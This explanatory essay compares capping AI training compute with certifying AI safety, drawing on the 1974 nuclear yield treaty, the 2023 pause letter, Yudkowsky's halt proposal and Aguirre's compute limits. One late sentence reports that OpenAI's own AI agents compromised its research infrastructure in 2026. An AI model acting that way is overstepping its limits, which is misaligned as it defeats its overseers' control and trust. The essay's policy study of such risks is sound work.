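# Capping AI capability instead of certifying AI safety

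## The missing safety standard, and what a cap needs instead

A cap on artificial intelligence (AI) forbids developers to go past a stated line, whether or not a system beyond that line would be safe. Some caps set an input line, which limits what goes into development, such as the number of arithmetic operations a company may use to train one model. Others set a capability line, which limits what a system can do, as defined by a test score, a measurement or a description in words. Caps entered public debate in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have since proposed hard limits on computation, an international treaty, and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual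 tasks.

Safety law for other products mostly relies on certification rules rather than caps. A certification rule allows a system only after someone has shown that it meets a standard of safe behaviour. A pharmaceutical company, for example, has to show in clinical trials that a drug is safe and works before the company may sell it. In some industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of limits on computation, points out that engineers in safety-critical fields compute figures such as the mean time between failures and publish them in their safety cases. AI developers had no comparable figure to publish. A regulator needs a test that an inspector can apply, and nobody could say what test an advanced AI would have to pass to count as safe.

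### The objection before 2023

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody could yet give governments a workable recommendation for keeping control of AI. A regulation requiring AI systems to be "safe and controllable" "would carry no weight", because the terms had no precise meanings and engineers had no widely known method for making a system safe and controllable. The second problem is more serious, since even if a legislature defined the terms, inspectors would have no way to check a system against the definition. Russell thought a standard would become feasible after the research had succeeded. Applications might then have to conform to set design templates before anyone could sell them, and software vendors could propose further templates if they supplied proofs that these were safe and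 controllable.

Andrew Critch, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that a technical field usually needs some traction before governments can demand that institutions apply its results. Critch also asked how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting and the setting keeps changing. In a comment, Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the question more generally: "how do we test that this system will consistently have property P" if we can test for P only during training?

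Christiano was less sure that most of the danger lay there, commenting that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that observers would have recognised as a problem during training. If they are right, ordinary testing catches a good part of the harm, and the gap in the law is narrower than Russell's sentence suggests.

Beyond these statements the record is thin, and some of what looks like an early version of the objection is a different argument. In 2016 the White House asked the public for advice on AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that would later draft a treaty to halt AI development, recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space." It cited the uncertainty among experts and the good that AI research could do, not the lack of a safety standard. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016)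 excerpts other responses that come closer to the objection. Critch, then at MIRI, wrote that machine learning needed the habits of computer security, where people learn whether a system is secure by searching creatively for ways to break it. A fixed checklist is a poor substitute for that search. The professional society AAAI called for a discipline of AI safety engineering, which implies that none existed, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. This was a small cap, though the same submission opposed any curtailing of AI research because of fears about superintelligence.

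People who wanted regulation in those years seldom said what an inspector would do. The wiki entry *Regulation and AI Risk* describes several of them as "vague on the details". It lists a 2012 proposal by Yampolskiy and Fox for review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities, but such boards also need criteria.

Once governments began to draft AI laws, legal scholars took up the objection that alignment researchers had raised. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined four common proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and asked what standards an agency would use for each when technical experts had reached no consensus. They noted that some regulatory goals need technology that does not exist. In their short version for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023),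 they wrote that licensing might be infeasible even at best, because it needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for pre-market tests, which would take "months, if not years to establish". At worst, they thought, it could undermine public safety and competition.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared the text of European, American and Chinese rules with the technical methods then available. They cited a 2023 review that found no safety evaluations for many kinds of risk. Researchers were also unsure whether the existing evaluations measured what they were supposed to measure. Better enforcement tools would not have closed this gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that could enforce rules automatically, but even these would first need technically precise norms of safe development. For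 instance, a rule that models must not deceive their users would need a general test for deception, and the paper says only that researchers may be able to develop one.

Some critics thought a ban would run into the same trouble. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a LessWrong forum post, asks how a law would define AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) or the act of "trying to write an AGI". Its author was unsure how much this difficulty mattered. It matters a good deal if the law depends on officials reading research plans or code, because telling AGI research from ordinary software work takes nearly as much expertise as telling safe AI from dangerous AI. Outlawing the bad outcome doesn't help either, because killing people is already illegal and the developer to worry about sincerely expects the program to be harmless.

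### A limit of 150 kilotons

A law that limits a quantity doesn't have to define AGI. In arms control, for example, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty doesn't define a safe weapon, so nobody has to judge whether a given device is acceptable, as they would under a certification rule. Under the treaty, a test of 140 kilotons is lawful and a test of 200 kilotons is a breach, regardless of the device's purpose or how careful its designers were.

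The 150-kiloton threshold came out of bargaining. Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Soviet Foreign Ministry at the talks, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations finished the text in about three weeks but left the threshold blank. The Soviet weapons ministries had wanted a sliding quota, with one or two tests of more than a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The delegation set this aside, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit, and Brezhnev accepted while Gromyko was still arguing for 200. Timerbaev heard this story from a former deputy of Kissinger's ten years after the event and considered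 it fairly reliable.

So the choice of 150 kilotons over 200 did not come from a theory of nuclear danger. Timerbaev explains that a limit in that range was acceptable because both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads and had much less need for very large tests. The limit still constrained them, because once both governments began to observe it in 1976, neither could test a new weapon above 150 kilotons without breaking it. Between 1969 and 1973, the United States had exploded seven devices above that yield and the Soviet Union eighteen.

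Agreeing on a yield limit was much easier than checking whether a test exceeded it. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, but an explosion in granite produces a different reading from an equal explosion in sedimentary rock. The parties therefore agreed to exchange geological data on their test sites and the yields of two explosions in each distinct test area, so that the other side could calibrate its instruments. Weapon designers also could not predict a yield exactly. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the two governments' understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

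That left plenty of room for dispute. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), an advocacy paper against the agreement, accused the Soviet Union of violations and complained that the treaty had no verification guarantees. Both governments had announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but the treaty came into force only on 11 December 1990. The text had taken three weeks, but it took sixteen years, joint verification experiments and a new protocol to make verification good enough for ratification. The protocol added on-site inspection for tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. For those above 50 kilotons, it also added a second way of measuring yield, the hydrodynamic method, which tracks the shock wave in the ground close to the explosion.

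The talks also exposed a loophole that any limit on a quantity has to deal with. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as making underground stores for gas, and the devices for this work are essentially the same as weapons. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore put the same 150-kiloton limit on peaceful explosions. It allowed a group of explosions to total up to 1.5 megatons, provided that observers could establish that each one stayed below 150 kilotons. A limit that applies regardless of purpose stops people from passing off a weapon test as civil engineering, but it also rules out some real civil engineering projects.

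### Compute and scale

For AI, the nearest thing to a yield is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes something like 10^25 FLOP.

Two rough calculations produce such totals. The first works from the design of the model. A language model has a number N of adjustable values, its parameters, and learns from a number D of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so that

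C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of full speed, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A developer can do both calculations before the run begins, and an inspector with access to the data centre can check the one based on hardware.

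The difficulty is access. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues found no way for an outsider to verify that a large training run was even under way. They mentioned proposals for chips that would report or limit their own computations. Such chips would help with monitoring compute in roughly the way the calibration data helped with seismology.

Compute interests regulators because of its connection with what a model can do. Developers track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, where lower is better. As compute C grows, loss L has tended to fall along a smooth curve of the form

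L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

where L₀ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their own training runs. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the loss above the floor, which is one reason why developers kept building training runs ten times the size of the last. Models with lower loss are generally more capable, but the relation is loose, and a particular skill may appear earlier or later than the curve would lead anyone to expect.

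Algorithmic progress also moves the curve. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less training compute, and a given number of FLOP produces a lower loss. A fixed compute limit therefore permits more capable systems each year. A limit on pretraining alone would also miss the capability added by later training and by extra computation while a model is answering. Limits on nuclear yield did not have this problem, because a kiloton did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974.

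Under existing laws, training a model above a compute threshold triggers duties but is not forbidden. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and then requires the provider to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. The threshold is simple to state, but the tests are supposed to reflect the state of the art, so the law again depends on the evaluations that Reuel and colleagues found missing or doubtful.

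### The argument for a cap

Advocates of caps rarely set their reasoning out in full. In its general form it runs as follows.

1. A rule that a government can enforce needs a test that an inspector can apply.
2. No test of safe behaviour exists for advanced AI.
3. The test for a cap is a number or a description, which an inspector can apply without judging whether a system is safe.
4. What lies below the line is tolerable.
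5. Therefore a government can enforce a cap now, while it cannot yet enforce a certification rule.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A certification rule without a test either blocks every AI system, which amounts to a halt, or allows every system based on paperwork.

The second is a matter of degree, since evaluations of some dangerous behaviours do exist. They are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a model helps a tester plan a weapon, the tester knows it has that ability, but a model that fails to help may be harmless or may have been tested badly. This asymmetry favours capability lines, which need a test that detects an ability, not one that proves good conduct. Capability lines are still vulnerable to poor tests, which will pass systems that are already over the line.

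The third premise holds for numerical caps only when someone can measure the quantity being capped. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was ratified sixteen years after it was signed, partly because of disputes over how to measure the yield of nuclear tests. The premise is less certain for caps defined by a description. A ban on "superintelligence" needs an inspector who can recognise it, which raises the same problem as defining AGI.

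Only the fourth premise contains a safety claim. A limit of 10^40 FLOP would satisfy the other premises and protect nobody, because no developer could come near it. To set a useful limit, somebody has to judge that the systems below it are acceptable, and under the second premise they have no test of safe behaviour to rely on. The remaining evidence is weaker. People have used models of a certain size for some years without a catastrophe, so more models of that size are probably tolerable. This inference is reasonable for the methods and uses of those years, but it weakens as algorithms improve, because a new model below the limit may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

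The capped quantity may also fail to track the danger. Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria for registering models may not track risk, and they cite a drug-discovery system, smaller than a large language model, that researchers had set to designing toxic molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. No plausible compute cap would have covered it. An advocate of caps can answer that they are meant to prevent people from losing control of AI much more capable than themselves, and that chemical weapons need separate laws. That seems a fair answer, but it narrows the fourth premise to the claim that systems below the cap are tolerable with respect to one kind of harm, and the advocate has to say which.

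Even if all the premises hold, they show only that a government can enforce a cap. Whether a government should enforce one depends on what people would lose, because a cap also blocks developers whose systems would exceed it but still be safe. Under a working certification rule, those developers could have proved their systems were safe.

### Four questions for every proposal

Restriction proposals differ mostly in how they specify the third and fourth premises. Four questions reveal these differences, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty illustrates one possible answer to each.

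1. What does the rule measure? The treaty measures explosive yield, at one remove, through seismic waves.
2. Can anyone measure it before the system exists? Weapon designers could predict a yield within a margin, and the other side learned the result only after the explosion. For a dangerous AI system, afterwards may be too late.
3. Why does the line sit where it does? The 150 kilotons came from a negotiation between governments that had little further use for bigger tests.
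4. What ends the restriction? An exit condition states what must be true before anyone raises a cap or ends a halt. The treaty looked towards a stricter rule, and its first article bound both sides to go on negotiating until they had stopped all nuclear weapon tests. Governments concluded a comprehensive test ban in 1996. It has never entered into force, and the 150-kiloton limit still stands.

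## The March 2023 pause letter and Yudkowsky's reply

The first widely noticed proposal to cap AI was a short open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting several AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who had written four years earlier that a law demanding "safe and controllable" AI would carry no weight. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached the press a week later, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4. On 29 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in TIME that its proposal was inadequate.

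### A line named after a model

The institute called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Developers could keep improving and selling their existing systems, and AI research in general could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, added that the request concerned only the very few companies able to train such models.

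Most of the letter's problems come from defining its limit by a product, GPT-4, instead of a quantity. On the day the letter came out, Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter doesn't define a model's "power". GPT-4 scored well on many academic tests but still made trivial mistakes in logic. A rival could have been better at mathematics and worse at law, and nobody had said how to weigh those differences.

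Taken literally, "more powerful than GPT-4" is a limit on capability, and an inspector can compare the abilities of two models only when both exist. But the labs had to stop before training, so they needed to know in advance whether a model would exceed the limit. The letter criticizes "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", which are abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having planned them. If that description was right, no lab could have said beforehand whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

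The institute tried to clarify the pause's scope in its FAQ. It first restated the pause as one on models "larger than GPT-4". Further down, it conceded that people did not know what "more powerful" meant. It said most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

A cap on size differs from a cap on compute because size usually means only the number of parameters. A model with half of GPT-4's parameters and four times its training text would need twice the compute, so a size cap set at GPT-4's level would permit it, while a compute cap set at that level would forbid it. Developers were already considering this distinction. In April, Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that OpenAI's chief executive thought the era of giant models had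 ended.

A lab can calculate a training run's compute before it begins, but comparing the result with GPT-4 required GPT-4's figure. OpenAI had not released it, so only OpenAI could have said exactly where the limit lay. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's brief for governments dated 12 April, had to rely on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. He put GPT-4 at about eight times the compute of Minerva, the next largest model, and about seventy times that of GPT-3. If Cottier was roughly right, other labs could have trained models with several times Minerva's compute without breaking the pause. The cap would have kept OpenAI at GPT-4's level while its competitors caught up.

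An early draft of the letter had a clearer target, because it mentioned "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An inspector can at least ask whether a particular training run is under way. But OpenAI told Wired that it was not training GPT-5 (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*), and the final letter omits the phrase.

### Six months to write a standard

The letter gives no reason for choosing six months. In its FAQ, the institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but admitted that the work it wanted done would "undoubtedly take longer". OpenAI's experience also suggests that the work would take longer, since the company spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 after training it and used part of that time to decide its own standards for release. The letter proposed about the same amount of time for competing companies and outside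 experts to agree on standards for everyone.

The pause capped capability to give the labs and independent experts time to write those standards as shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a certification rule.

The problem Russell described therefore returns when the six months end. In criminal law, "beyond a reasonable doubt" is how sure a jury must be to convict. A jury also has a definition of the crime, but an auditor in 2023 had no comparable definition of a safe AI system. A footnote to the letter claims "ample legal precedent" and cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should function appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That wording is about as open to interpretation as "safe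 and controllable". It is also a less demanding standard, since a system can pose a risk that most people would call reasonable and still leave considerable doubt about its safety.

In its April brief, the institute said labs should stop "until" they had protocols to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which replaced the pause's fixed term with an exit condition. It also asked governments to require certification by accredited outside auditors before companies deployed high-risk systems, and to give developers access to large amounts of compute only after a comprehensive risk assessment. The second proposal would require an assessment before a large training run rather than forbid the run, and somebody would have to judge whether the assessment was good enough. One test the brief cites for possible use by auditors is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for power-seeking and unethical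 behaviour that researchers had posted six days earlier.

The institute's favorite precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), and at the conference they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the others safely. The pause letter likewise proposed stopping first and writing the rules during the pause. The approach worked for the biologists partly because they could match each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, such as a sealed laboratory. AI developers had no equally definite precautions to match to their models.

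The letter says that if the labs do not agree quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". It also asks for a "public and verifiable" pause but does not say how to verify it. James Grimmelmann, a professor at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not take the regulatory problems seriously. The April brief partly addressed this criticism. It suggested that governments monitor data centres, that sellers of computing power check who their customers are, and that software built into the chips alert regulators to unauthorised large runs. These methods all detect the use of compute. They could not have shown that a model was more powerful than GPT-4, so the government moratorium would have needed a different threshold from the one in the letter.

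### The answer from the labs

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the first reports appeared, and more than 30,000 had by September. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Fortune (2023) found a handful of signatories who listed Google or Microsoft as their employer. Because the letter leaked before the institute was ready, pranksters added some false names, which the institute later removed.

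The real signatories did not all want the same thing. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was not personally worried about existential dangers and wanted people to have some experience with one model before companies raced to build the next. The psychologist Gary Marcus told a Senate subcommittee in May that he had signed "spiritually, not literally". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases, and wasn't sure that anyone needed to stop training GPT-5. His proposal would require safety certification before release but would not cap training.

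Some critics objected to drawing the line according to how powerful a system is. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that the risks were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the real danger was that models like GPT-4 would make damaging mistakes once companies connected them to the internet. Both objections contradict the premise that systems below the line are tolerable. The institute replied that it cared about present harms too. That is consistent with its other proposals, but it doesn't answer the objections to the cap, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not restrict GPT-4 itself.

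A day after the news, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found plenty of commentary but hardly any response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate different approaches to safety, but did not say whether it would pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a fuller answer on a podcast, reported by Mollman (2023) in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers to pause, he asked what that would achieve if others carried on, and said there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, agreed that only governments could enforce a moratorium, but saw this as a reason against one, because they would be pausing technology they didn't understand.

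OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to where the letter drew the line. At an MIT event in April, he said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In the Senate a month later, he said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin within six months. The company closest to the line thus expected to hold off on its next major model for about as long as the letter asked, though it promised nothing, so the pause would not have restrained it much.

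Altman also thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong idea. He thought what mattered was audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model had to pass, and he asked what labs would do when the six months ended: "do we pause for another six?" This is a strong objection to a fixed term, but his alternative needs the standards that the pause was supposed to provide time for. He spoke of standards to pass "before training", and since nobody can test a model before training it, such a rule would have to rely on tests of earlier models.

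Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on what threshold a licensing law should use. Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate, and gave as examples the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. A lab could cross these thresholds if it had a licence.

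No lab paused in response to the letter. On 30 May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and said that competition had, if anything, intensified. The same day, many industry leaders who had not signed the letter, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that 22 words hardly left room for more nuance than the letter. The statement was probably easier to sign because it set no limit on AI capability and asked nobody to stop.

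Tegmark later attributed the outcome to competition. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause, but no company could pause alone. In September, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, described the companies as "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. By then the institute was asking for licences that developers could get only by proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". OpenAI did interrupt some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, because its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

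### Yudkowsky's argument for a halt

Yudkowsky had worked for some twenty years on the danger of AI smarter than people. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he did not sign the letter because he thought nobody could solve the problem in six months. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years to offset more efficient algorithms, and would not exempt themselves or their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

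Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but only with precision, preparation and new scientific insight, which nobody had. He argued that developers did not know how to make an AI care about people. Without that, he expected a superhuman system to use the world for its own ends and everyone on Earth to die. He described OpenAI's plan as having some future AI solve this problem, and said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan.

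Yudkowsky made two further claims to argue for stopping immediately. Nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lay, so a lab might cross one without noticing. A fatal mistake would also leave nobody to learn from it, so the first serious attempt had to succeed. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first ideas to GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half that time.

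Yudkowsky wrote that if artificial general intelligence had to meet even the standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow". An engineer has to show that a bridge will hold before it opens. On this view, applying the same rule to AI would have halted development, because no developer at the time could show that its system was safe.

The comparison leaves out how engineers developed their standards. They can calculate the load on a bridge because they have tested the materials and studied bridges that collapsed. Doctors also learn from failure, and they prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials on a limited number of patients have shown what the drugs do. If AI developers could learn this way, the lack of a standard would be a reason to start small and watch closely, which is roughly how Altman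 defended releasing models step by step. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that developers can learn too little from small failures about a system smarter than they are. Much of his argument depends on that claim, and the bridge comparison doesn't support it.

Yudkowsky wants to restrict AI because he thinks it is dangerous, and he wants the restriction to be an indefinite halt because nobody has a reliable test for whether a design is safe. If nobody could certify AI but the worst it could do was crash some websites, a halt would have little support, since companies release most software without proving that it meets any safety standard and hardly anyone wants to forbid that. If careless work on superhuman AI were as deadly as Yudkowsky believes but engineers had a reliable test for a safe design, governments could license the designs that passed, and an indefinite halt would be hard to justify.

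Yudkowsky treats the fact that nobody knows how to build a superhumanly smart AI safely as part of his evidence for the danger. He predicts that everyone will die if somebody builds one under anything like present conditions, and this ignorance is the most important of those conditions. It is weak evidence by itself, because something that nobody can prove safe may still be harmless. His prediction also depends on the claims that an AI will not care about people unless someone knows how to make it care, and that people could not stop it afterwards. A reader can reject both claims and still agree with him that a safety standard is missing.

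In one passage, Yudkowsky did rely almost entirely on ignorance as a reason to stop. He thought that current systems were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness, but wrote that after another step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, nobody would be able to say even that this was probably true. He argued that people who cannot tell whether they are creating a self-aware being do not know what they are doing and should stop. The stakes here are moral as well as practical, since such a being might have rights, but the argument does not depend on a forecast of extinction.

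The size of the danger matters most for how much a government should pay to enforce the halt. An engineer would keep a bridge closed if it had one chance in ten of collapsing, so a person far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky can accept the comparison and want training to stop. Such people exist in some numbers. The institute's April brief cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the level of human extinction. (The survey asked about advanced AI in general, and the risk from the next training run could be much smaller.)

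The case for airstrikes, however, depends on Yudkowsky's near-certainty about extinction. If extinction is close to certain, almost any plan that might prevent it is justified. If the chance is one in ten, adding a few percentage points to the risk of nuclear war offsets much of the plan's benefit, and the plan might not work. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said he had been frank about the risks partly so that honest opponents could argue that they were too high. He also denied having called for a nuclear first strike, and did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

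### The two caps on the four questions

The letter compares a planned model's capability with GPT-4's. Yudkowsky instead proposed a ceiling on computing power, which can be measured in FLOP, but he gave no figure and did not say how large a "large" training run is. This omission is easier to fix than the letter's reliance on a comparison with GPT-4, because a legislator could add a FLOP limit to his proposal and leave the rest unchanged, which is more or less what MIRI's later draft treaty does. Yudkowsky also considered an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology and kept below the level of talking or planning. This would have made capability matter again, since an inspector would have to judge when a system had begun to plan. He said he would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all.

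A compute ceiling can also work before a dangerous system exists, because developers can calculate a training run's total compute in advance and governments can count chips as manufacturers sell them. The letter's limit on "powerful" systems has this advantage only if one replaces "powerful" with the proxy from the FAQ.

The letter and Yudkowsky's reply differ more in their reasons for where to draw the line. The letter sets its line at GPT-4, the best public model in March 2023, but contains no argument that GPT-4 was the last tolerable one. It raises concerns about propaganda and lost jobs from systems that already existed. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows where the danger begins, so development should stop well short of any point where it might. That explains why he wanted to close existing clusters as well as forbid record-setting training runs. But this reasoning doesn't produce a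 specific limit, because someone who can't locate the threshold can't say how far below it is far enough. He didn't ask anyone to delete GPT-4, so he too treated some existing systems as tolerable, on the evidence that people had used them and survived.

The letter sets a minimum of six months for the pause, and the April brief adds that protocols must exist before it ends. Yudkowsky set no date or formal condition for ending the halt. His article implies that it could end once somebody knows how to build superhuman AI without killing everyone, perhaps thirty years later. He did not say who would decide this or what evidence they would need. On his account, they could not find out by building such a system and watching it, because the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

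## Hard limits on training compute, and why they have to fall

Yudkowsky asked for a ceiling on computing power without saying how high it should be. Two other proposals from 2023 gave a number, where the pause letter had used GPT-4 as its yardstick. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, argued in a paper that November for a hard limit on the computation behind any one neural network, and two advocates of global compute caps drafted an international treaty with a limit of its own. Algorithmic progress is a problem for both proposals because it loosens any fixed limit on compute.

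### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre has changed his figures over time. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), the paper's September 2024 revision, works through an example with limits of 10^26 FLOP for training a network and 10^16 operations a second for running it. The training limit would have allowed about five times the computation used for GPT-4, which he estimates at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second limit is on how fast a system runs. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion operations to produce one token, and Aguirre estimates that keeping up with human thought takes about seven tokens a second. A GPT-4-sized network at the limit would therefore run about two and a half times as fast as a person thinks. Aguirre wanted such a limit because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He compares human supervisors to a chief executive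 whose entire staff works 100 times as fast as the chief executive.

He gives three reasons for limiting computation instead of capability or risk. First, more training compute has reliably produced more capable general-purpose models. Second, auditors can count computation with little ambiguity, given good rules for counting it. Third, only a few companies supply the hardware. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips, and a few others, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. A government could therefore check compliance with the help of a handful of large firms, without watching everyone who writes software.

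The counting rules matter because a developer could otherwise train ten networks just under the limit and merge them, or use a large existing model to teach a new one with little compute. Aguirre would count all the computation spent on preparing the data and on any earlier network that went into the new one. He also wants the rules to use 16-bit arithmetic as the standard, because the same chip can perform ten or more times as many operations when it works with less precise numbers.

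His argument for putting the line near GPT-4 is weaker than his argument for using compute as the measure. He writes that 10^25 FLOP "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability", and compares this with the roughly 10^24 atoms in a kilogram of uranium, a number that also makes a great difference. Physicists can derive uranium's critical mass from its measured properties, but nobody has derived a critical number of operations. He also argues, more modestly, that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people lose control of it, that competition will be harder to interrupt later, and that a company that has paid for a dangerous system will feel great pressure to use it. Those are reasons to stop early, but they would have supported a limit of 10^25 or 10^24 equally well.

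In 2025 Aguirre published a longer essay, *Keep the Future Human*, with much higher limits. Its eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation behind a model's output and a cap of 10^20 operations a second on the rate of computation. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations a second, the speed of about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. Aguirre says of the 10^27 figure only that it exceeded the compute of any system trained by then, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower cap.

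So the training cap rose tenfold and the speed cap ten-thousandfold. The new speed cap covers a whole system of connected networks, so it is not strictly comparable with the old one. But the change is hard to reconcile with his reason for having a speed cap. By his numbers for GPT-4, a system at the 2025 limit could think about 25,000 times as fast as a person, or run 25,000 copies at human speed.

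Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and thinks only quite a low cap would prevent AGI capable of disrupting society. The 10^27 cap is too high to do this, and is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He relies on other rules for everything short of superintelligence.

### A treaty with two thresholds

The draft treaty sets its limit, the "moratorium threshold", a thousand times lower, initially at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would have to prohibit anyone, including their own armed forces, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above it. The treaty also sets a lower "danger threshold", initially at 10^21 FLOP. Developers of systems between the two thresholds could proceed only if they showed that they were following appropriate safeguards.

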